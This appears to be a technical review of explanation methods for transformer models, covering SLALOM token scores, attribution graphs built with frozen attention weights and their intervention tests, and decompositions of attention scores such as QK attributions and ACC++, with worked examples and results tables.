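A token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present. In a model trained on IMDb reviews, for instance, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so nearly any other word could outweigh it.

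Suppose "movie" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0, and "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2. In the text "awful movie", softmax gives "awful" a weight of 0.88 and "movie" a weight of 0.12, so the output is $0.88 \times (-3) + 0.12 \times 0.5 = -2.58$. Removing "awful" raises the output by 3.08, to 0.5. Removing "movie" lowers it by 0.42, to −3. An additive model with weights of −3.08 for "awful" and 0.42 for "movie" and a constant of 0.08 reproduces the output for all three texts. The table shows what happens when "awful" appears twice.

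| Text | SLALOM | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| movie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| awful | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| awful movie | −2.58 | −2.58 |
| awful awful | −3.00 | −6.08 |
| awful awful movie | −2.78 | −5.67 |

If the model is a SLALOM, one can work out both scores for a vocabulary of $V$ words from $2V - 1$ runs. The output for a single word is that word's value. The output for a pair of words with different values shows how the weight is divided between them, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is the difference in importance. Real models aren't SLALOMs, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of runs instead. A fast version uses random pairs of words from the text, and a second version, designed for accuracy, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

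SLALOM's output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text. If "not" and "bad" are both negative on their own, SLALOM can't make "not bad" positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the meaning of phrases, and they don't recommend it for models that are linear.

The table gives the mean squared errors of three simple models fitted to the transformers' outputs on the artificial reviews: a linear model, an additive model with a separate weight for each position, and SLALOM.

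| Transformer | Linear | Additive, by position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 2 layers | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

SLALOM fits every model best, by a clear margin for the two BERT models and a slight one for GPT-2. The model in the middle column, which has separate weights for each position, includes the linear model as a special case, so it should fit at least as well. Its larger error therefore can't reflect a limit of additive models, and probably comes from the penalty used in fitting its 300 weights.

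The linear errors are also smaller than one might expect from the experiment with "perfect". The word frequencies and weights imply that the true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary roughly as much, a linear model accounts for over 90% of their variation on ordinary texts, even though it fails badly on repeated words.

### Ranking tokens and predicting the size of a change

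The most direct test of an additive explanation is to delete several tokens and compare the predicted change in the output with the actual change. Leemann and colleagues did this on real reviews, removing up to 10 random tokens. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, relevance propagation. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation had similar errors, and the researchers suggest this may be about as low as the error of a linear explanation can get.

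It isn't certain that the gain comes from the softmax. SLALOM had learned from deletions of up to five tokens, so about half of the test was close to its training data. Relevance propagation involves no fitting, and the standard forms of LIME and SHAP also learn from copies with far more words missing. An additive model fitted to the same small deletions as SLALOM would have shown how much of the gain comes from the softmax.

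SLALOM's advantage disappears in tests that use only the ranking of the tokens. In the table below, higher scores are better for deletion and lower scores are better for insertion, which adds the top-ranked tokens first to an empty text. Scores are averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2.

| Method | IMDb, insertion | IMDb, deletion | Yelp, insertion | Yelp, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, accurate version | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 |
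| SLALOM, fast version | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.801 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

(A caption in the paper labels the first column as deletion, but the text makes clear that it is insertion.)

On IMDb, SHAP and the accurate version of SLALOM are practically tied. On Yelp, SHAP ranks tokens much better in the deletion test, and even the fast version of SLALOM beats the accurate one, possibly because the accurate version learns only from nearly complete texts, while a deletion test eventually removes most of the text.

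To rank tokens, SLALOM also has to reduce its two scores to one. Leemann and colleagues use $v \exp(s)$, which they derive as the slope of the output when a token gradually fades out. But their own calculation gives a slope of $\alpha_i (v_i - F)$, which isn't proportional to $v_i \exp(s_i)$ because it subtracts the output $F$ from $v_i$. Their score is instead the token's contribution at fixed attention weights, so the ranking leaves out the shift in the weights that SLALOM was designed to capture.

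A list of scores can therefore rank the tokens usefully and still be wrong about how much the output will change. In the "awful awful movie" example, the additive model correctly treats "awful" as the word that matters and could get a perfect score on a deletion test, but it predicts that deleting one "awful" will raise the output by 3.08, when the actual rise is 0.20.

### Scores for combinations of tokens

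Other methods keep the additive form but add scores for combinations of tokens. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) fit such models to a network's outputs on randomly masked inputs and test them on new masks. On inputs too long for methods that list every possible combination, *SPEX* predicted the outputs significantly better than methods with one score per feature on all three of its datasets. In the *ProxySPEX* experiments, a purely additive fit stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while the fit with combinations kept improving. These results suggest that one score per token can't capture all of the network's behavior, even with more data. The softmax may not be the cause, since MLPs and the meaning of the text also make the effect of one token depend on the others.

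Additive scores remain competitive for ranking words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME, SHAP and a SHAP variant on a 0.8-billion-parameter decision model. All three did better than leave-one-out scores and random order on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion. The four-layer BERT example may explain why these approximate scores beat exactly measured effects. Removing either word from "perfect perfect" leaves the model's output at 2.5, so both words have a leave-one-out score of zero. If an empty text has log odds of zero, their Shapley values are 1.25 each. Neither score correctly predicts the effects of both the first removal and the second, but the Shapley values at least rank "perfect" above words that have no effect.

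## Attribution graphs that hold attention weights fixed

Scores for tokens or combinations of tokens leave out the steps between the input and the output. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to show those steps for one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital". An edge shows how much one feature adds to another.

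*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The edges are calculated with attention weights held fixed, so they measure contributions, which may differ from effects.

### Replacing the MLPs

Where DecompX and TensorLens freeze the MLPs' activation ratios, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs altogether. They train a *transcoder*, a second network that reads an MLP's input and tries to reproduce its output with only a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

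$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $f^\ell$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero.

The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

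Ameisen and colleagues then ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

### The local replacement model

A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They run the original once, record its internal values, and set up the copy as follows:

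1. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and a constant error term at each layer and position supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong.
2. Every attention head uses its recorded attention weights.
3. Every normalisation step uses its recorded divisor.

On this one prompt, all activations and logits of the copy now equal those of the original. The thresholds on the features are the only nonlinear operations left.

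The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} d_s^{\,\ell}\, \Pi_p\, e_t$$

One unit of the source writes the vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and the target reads the residual stream with the vector $e_t$. The sum covers every path $p$ between them. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$, which multiplies the vector by $a^h_{ij} W^h$. Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the recorded attention weight and $W^h$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. $\Pi_p$ is the product of these steps, including the fixed normalisation divisors.

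For example, suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 2, and two heads carry its output to the last position. One head attends to the word with a weight of 0.6 and, at full attention, would raise the target by 0.5 per unit of activation. The other attends to it with a weight of 0.1 and, at full attention, would lower the target by 1 per unit. The edge is then $2 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 1) = 0.4$.

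Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through each layer in 13 ways, counting the residual stream, so ten layers allow about 138 billion paths. A single backward pass from the target through the frozen model gives the totals for all sources at once, without listing the paths.

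In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the first letters of those words, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The full graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes.

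### Does the graph add up?

The error terms ensure that the edges into a feature always sum to its input before the threshold (its *preactivation*), however bad the transcoder is. If the transcoder produced only zeros, the error terms would equal the whole output of every MLP, and the sums would still be exact. A more informative measure is how much of the sum comes from features and tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues score attribution graphs in two ways. *Completeness* is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens without passing through an error term.

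On a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower with single-layer transcoders because they need longer paths, and some influence is lost to error terms at every step. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

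Pruning lowers these scores further. In the graph for another acronym, going from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph can't trace an influence back past them. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the words, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

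### Does it predict interventions in the replacement model?

In the local replacement model, an edge gives the exact direct effect of removing its source. Activation thresholds complicate indirect effects. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero gets 3 from one source and −1 from another, so its activation is 2. Removing the first source lowers its preactivation by 3, to −1, but its activation falls only to 0. The change passed on to later features is therefore 2 instead of 3. An intervention can also switch on features that were inactive on the original prompt and have no node in the graph.

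To summarise indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues compute an *influence score*. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node to sum to 1, multiply along each path and add up the paths. With $M$ for the matrix of scaled edges, the influence scores are

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Influence scores, like attention rollout scores, are never negative. If a source raises a target by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another, its influence score is large even though its total effect is zero. So even in the replacement model, influence scores can rank effects wrongly, and they don't measure the size of those effects.

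### Does it predict interventions in the original model?

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and these changes was 0.72. Influence also predicted the change in the model's output better than the direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

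The correlation of 0.72 is fairly strong, but Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights at their recorded values in the original model too. They note that a direct edge is then almost bound to agree with the experiment, because both use the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects really test the graph, and the 0.72 doesn't separate them from the direct ones.

A more demanding test applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement declined with each further layer. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, while their magnitudes became badly wrong, especially with the larger transcoders.

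Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from freezing the normalisation divisors, which change with the disturbance in the original model. The test held the attention weights fixed in both models, so they can't explain the decline. Letting them change in the original model would add another source of error.

The case studies still mostly worked. Suppressing Haiku's features for the 6 in 36 + 59 changed its output from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

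However, these interventions were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to set activations to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero did too little. Such tests can support the general route through a graph without confirming the sizes of its edges.

### Ablating features in an unmodified image model

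Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a test that let the attention weights change. In *DifFRACT*, they built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. In its earlier layers, the image patches and the words have separate MLPs but attend to each other. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of 32 MLPs, then built local replacement models in much the same way as Ameisen and colleagues. Each graph explains the preactivation of one feature at one denoising step.

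They tested 86 graphs. In each, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated these one at a time in the original model by subtracting each feature's contribution to the MLP output at its position, then ran the model normally and recorded how the preactivations of the other 29 changed. They didn't repeat this in the replacement model, because the graph would agree with it by definition.

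The table gives the average correlations between influence and the size of the effect, with the range over graphs in brackets. The last two columns show how much of the explained feature's input came from other features and from error terms.

| Explained feature | Spearman | Pearson | From features | From error terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (51 graphs) | 0.68 (0.35 to 0.90) | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.91) | 46% | 30% |
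| Text (35 graphs) | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.73) | 0.74 (0.37 to 0.93) | 84% | 3.5% |

The graphs for text features leave much less to the error terms but rank the effects less well, so a more complete sum doesn't guarantee better predictions. Mazur and colleagues found that the graphs are better at identifying the few strongest connections than at ordering the rest. Pairs with similar influence scores could differ in their real effects by a factor of ten or more, especially in the text graphs.

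The 86 explained features came from the case studies and aren't a representative sample. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. In two other image models, with 80 graphs each, the average Spearman correlation was 0.62 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.58 for SD3.5-medium.

The correlation of 0.68 for image features is close to Ameisen and colleagues' 0.72, even though this test recomputed the attention weights. This is encouraging, but the models, transcoders and ablations all differed, so the comparison can't show how much freezing the weights lowers the correlation. Removing one feature at one position is also a small change, which may not shift the attention weights much.

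Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph helps choose features for an intervention. FLUX tends to generate a red stop sign even when prompted for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared several ways of choosing those three. For eight such prompts, with 30 images each, one person judged the results without knowing which method had produced them.

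| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen from the graph got the colour right more often than features chosen by simple co-activation, but the difference isn't statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often. The intervention multiplied each activation by −80, far outside the range where a linear edge would be expected to predict the size of a change.

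### Checks on open language models

Anthropic has released an open-source library for finding circuits of this kind. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the library on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has already selected "accountant". In the graphs, features for the planned word fed other features that promote "an".

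Hanna and Ameisen found that the probability of "an" fell when they set the planning features to zero on examples the models had got right, and rose when they multiplied the features by five on examples the models had got wrong. Neither change made much difference when the correct article was "a", which the models produce more readily. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but multiplying them didn't help.

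They then froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. This supports the graph's indirect route through the features that promote "an". As with Haiku, they changed several features at once, so the test can't confirm the size of any one edge.

### Features that change where a head attends

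An attribution graph that holds attention weights fixed has no edge for a feature that influences the output only by changing those weights. Suppose a head at the last position attends to two earlier words. Full attention to the first word would raise the target feature by 2, and full attention to the second would lower it by 2. A feature $s$ at the last position adds 2 to the first word's attention score, and both scores are otherwise zero. The output of $s$ feeds into no value matrix or later feature.

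The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the target receives $1.76 - 0.24 = 1.52$. The graph has an edge of 1.76 from the first word and one of −0.24 from the second, which sum to exactly 1.52. But without $s$, both weights would be 0.5 and the target would receive 0, so $s$ is responsible for the entire 1.52 even though the graph doesn't show it as an input to the target.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a function near one point. A Taylor approximation also has the same slope as the function at that point, but the graph may not. For example, weakening $s$ by only a tenth lowers the target's input by 0.09, while the graph predicts no change.

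This may have happened in the acronym graph, where the word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by changing where heads attend. They chose case studies in which attention isn't central, and they report that the graphs are "essentially useless" for many other prompts, including a sentence about an Aunt Sally and a multiple-choice question.

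The intervention tests are badly suited to finding such omissions. If an experimenter removes $s$ but keeps the recorded attention weights, the target doesn't change, so the experiment appears to confirm the graph. Mazur and colleagues let the weights change, but they ablated only the features with the most influence in the graph, and a feature that acts only through the attention weights has no influence there. Ablating a random sample of active features and recomputing the attention could show how often the graphs miss a cause.

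An edge also doesn't show which heads contribute to it, because it adds up all the paths. In the earlier example, the edge of 0.4 is the sum of 0.6 from one head and −0.2 from another.

### Why researchers freeze the weights anyway

Freezing the attention weights makes an edge well defined, because credit doesn't have to be divided between a weight and a value. Tests with BERT by You and colleagues showed that letting the weights vary doesn't guarantee better predictions.

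Freezing the attention weights also keeps the edge strength $w_{s \to t}$ from depending on which other features are active. If the weights could change, every edge through a head would depend on all the features that affect its queries and keys. The part of the edge strength that runs only through the residual stream is the same for every prompt, apart from the normalisation divisors, so researchers can study it without a prompt.

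Tracing attention scores back to features would also take more computation. Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass per target node, so computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. An attention score, however, depends on pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions.

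Removing one of these limitations can also bring back another. To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues place features in the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. But the edges then have to pass through the original MLPs, which aren't linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the results may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt studied.

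## Explaining the attention scores themselves

An attribution graph with frozen weights can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. Several groups have tried to explain this by splitting attention scores into parts, one for each feature or component that influenced them. This split is exact for the scores but not for the attention weights, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position the head can attend to.

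### From scores to weights

Suppose the residual stream at query position $i$ is a sum of parts $y_m$, and the residual stream at key position $j$ is a sum of parts $z_n$. The parts can be features, or the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. If the normalisation divisors stay fixed, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n y_m^\top\, W_{QK}\, z_n$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term pairs one query-side part with one key-side part, and the terms add up to the score. The score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each side while the other stays the same.

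A term's size can be a poor guide to its effect on the attention weights. Suppose component A adds 4 to the scores of all three tokens, while B adds 2 to the first token's score only. A doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but B increases the first token's weight.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | First weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.79 |
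| Without A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Without B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |

Term A supplies two thirds of the first token's score, but removing it doesn't change the attention weights, while removing term B makes them equal. Some terms in real models behave like A. For example, GPT-2 adds a learned bias to every key. For a given query, this bias adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect where the head attends.

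Comparing two positions avoids this problem. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is the difference between their scores, $\ln(a_j / a_m) = s_j - s_m$, and that difference splits exactly into contributions. In the example, the first two scores differ by 2, and all of that difference comes from B.

We also double-count bilinear terms when we remove parts from both sides. If the query is 2 and the key is 3, the score is 6, and removing either one removes all 6. A similar ambiguity arises when both sides change. If the query rises from 1 to 2 and the key from 1 to 3, the score rises from 1 to 6. We can attribute 4 of this increase to the key and 1 to the query, or 2 to the key and 3 to the query, depending on which side we credit with the 2 that appears only when both change.

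*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how attention scores change when researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, and splits that change into a key term and a query term. Subtracting either term from the scores of selected heads changed attention over the full context by comparable amounts, but subtracting the key term always had the larger effect on the model's output. This may be partly because the key term includes the part of the score change that occurs only when both the keys and the queries change.

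### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues applied the decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025. At every layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a residual stream vector as a sum of a few active features. Each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature contributes one term to the attention score, called a *QK attribution*. The biases and the autoencoder's errors have their own terms, so the sum remains exact.

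To find out which heads are worth explaining, they also compute *head loadings*, which divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carry it. If source feature $s$ at position $j$ has activation $f_s$ and vector $d_s$, and target feature $t$ at position $i$ has activation $f_t$ and vector $d_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\; a^h_{ij}\; (d_s W^h) \cdot d_t$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ and $W^h$ are the same attention weight and matrix as in the edges of the frozen graphs. A loading is therefore still a contribution at fixed attention weights. The researchers use the loadings to choose heads, then use QK attributions to explain why those heads attended where they did.

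The frozen graphs had been useless on prompts such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The frozen graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the word. According to the QK attributions, the heads carrying this edge combined a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, and their scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with title features on the key side.

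To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the heads with high loadings (between 3% and 10% of all heads) used them to compute attention scores. The heads could therefore still copy the same information. Scaling the features to negative values made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts.

When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention weights of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when the steered heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so, a form of self-repair. If that's right, experiments with frozen weights can exaggerate how much a few heads matter when no weights are frozen.

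Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and correctly chose B. The frozen graph again had a direct edge from the letter "B" to the output. The QK attributions paired key-side "correct answer" features with the query-side bias and with query-side features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. So these heads seem to favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for an answer. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, in some runs also adding them to A or C, and the model's answer changed as expected. They couldn't work out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

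In the third case, Haiku was asked a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow or, in another version, whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" fed "plausible properties" features in the yellow version and "discordant statements" features in the red one, but the source features did not clearly explain the difference. The head loadings did, because different heads carried the edges in each version. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention scores of the "concordance heads", and pairing it with "red" lowered them. The "discordance heads" showed the opposite pattern.

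Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of one such head could also reverse the answer. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$, but the researchers report only attention patterns and attributions for the sums.

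A fourth prompt is a request in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand" (large). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

These interventions are better evidence than an ablation with frozen weights, because they change the attention scores and show that the output changes with them. But they cover a handful of prompts in one model, and most of them steer whole groups of features or heads. They support the proposed mechanisms but don't test whether each QK attribution has the right size.

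Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attributions explain scores rather than attention patterns. Their method ranks a position's terms by size, so A would come first in the example with A and B. A researcher can notice the problem by comparing the lists for all positions, and can find negative terms that keep a head away from a token, but the method doesn't pick out the important ones automatically. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order in the "Aunt Sally" case, although a model would need word order to choose between several aunts.

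*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested the influence of single features on a larger scale, in Gemma and Llama models. It flagged features that should strongly affect attention, using thresholds that account for the softmax, and paired each with another feature whose vector had the same length. In the key-side test, removing a flagged feature typically changed the average attention to its position by about 0.001, compared with about 0.00001 for most of the paired features. The changes look small partly because they are averaged over dozens of later positions.

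### Scoring a position against its competitors

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, included the competition between positions in the quantity they split. For a query with $d$ available positions, their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines the *relative attention* to position $j$ as its score minus the average of the other scores:

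$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{m \neq j} s_{im}$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into separate contributions, and anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels. In the example, the relative attention to the first token is $6 - 4 = 2$, of which A contributes 0 and B contributes 2.

When a position has more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive, but the reverse doesn't always hold. With scores of 1, 2 and −4, the relative attention to the first position is $1 - (-1) = 2$, yet its weight is only 0.27, less than a third. The −4 pulls the average of the other two scores down to −1, even though the position with score 2 gets most of the attention.

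Franco and Crovella use singular value decomposition to divide $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. They look for the smallest set of pairs that accounts for the relative attention, then for the smallest set of earlier components that wrote in those directions. They call what these components wrote a *signal*, and the approach *attention-causal communication* (ACC). ACC needs one run of the model, with no patching or trained features.

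It builds on earlier work with the same kind of directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) used them to trace how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification task. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that editing one or two such directions could control which name a head avoided.

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, replaces relative attention with the actual softmax. Its search for the query-side causes of one attention weight works as follows:

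1. Split the query position's residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's query-side directions. Each piece is a candidate signal.
2. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients, which here average the slope of the softmax while all the scores grow from zero to their actual values.
3. Remove the candidates in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

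On the key side, ACC++ removes a component's output in a given direction from all available positions at once, because softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of the others. The search stops once the weight is below $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of positions available to the query and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 20 positions and $k = 2.5$, the threshold is 0.125.

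In the example, integrated gradients assign exactly 0 to A and 0.454 to B, which is how far the weight falls without B. Recomputing the softmax also avoids the saturation problem. However, the search removes the signals that raise the weight most, so the resulting graph will usually omit signals that lower it.

Repeating the search for each component it finds produces a graph for one prompt. On indirect object identification, the average graphs were much smaller than with ACC:

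| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Removing all the signals in these graphs together always pushes the attention weight below the threshold, because the search doesn't stop until it does. Their removal is therefore enough to break the head's attention under the method's own test, but this isn't independent evidence. It is more informative to test whether ablating them changes the model's answers. Franco and colleagues found that ablation substantially changed performance on indirect object identification, while removing random signals had much weaker effects. The residual stream's cosine similarity before and after ablation was close to 0.99, so a large disruption is unlikely to explain the change.

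The graphs also show that one head can do the same job using different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name. Four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and an S-Inhibition head writes the matching signal at the last position. One of the Name Movers then attends to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name, the same Name Mover relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

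A language model wrote these labels, and a separate step tested whether a language model could use them to tell relevant contexts from random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues regard the labels as suggestive but not conclusive. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLPs, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it.

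### Other ways to divide a score

Instead of looking for features first, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare query–key pairs that match in some respect with pairs that don't. For a query $q$ and a key $k$, they compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

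where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples. If everything else is equal between the two groups, only the interactions due to the match remain. Singular value decomposition then gives the directions in which the queries and keys encode it.

Lee and colleagues first trained small attention heads on artificial data with two known variables. The method recovered the right number of directions for each variable as long as the head had room for both. Without that room, the head packed the variables into shared directions, and the method could not separate them cleanly. When the head had enough room, swapping the keys' coordinates for both variables between two tokens moved all of the attention from one token to the other.

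Results in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct were less complete. In one task, the model had to pick out items of a certain category from a list, and each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, had a single direction. Swapping the coordinates along these five directions moved much more attention from one category to another than swapping coordinates along random directions did. But some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use something outside these five directions.

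Another task gave the model a list of objects in boxes and asked questions such as which box held the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by the object itself. Lee and colleagues found two or three directions for position and nine or ten for the object. Changing either group moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it, while changing random directions had almost no effect. The tests did not measure whether the model then named a different box.

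They also split the scores into a part for the order, a part for the object and a remainder. The size of the remainder shows how much of the scores the two features leave unexplained. But the remainder affects the attention only to the extent that it differs between positions, as the example with A and B shows. If the two groups of directions overlap, the result also depends on which part they calculate first. The main limitation is that researchers have to decide in advance which features to look for.

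The model's parameters can also be split. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes the query and key matrices as sums of simple components, so $W_{QK}$ becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives an example from an induction head, a head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. A query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name contributed strongly to the head's attention pattern, and ablating these components suppressed the pattern.

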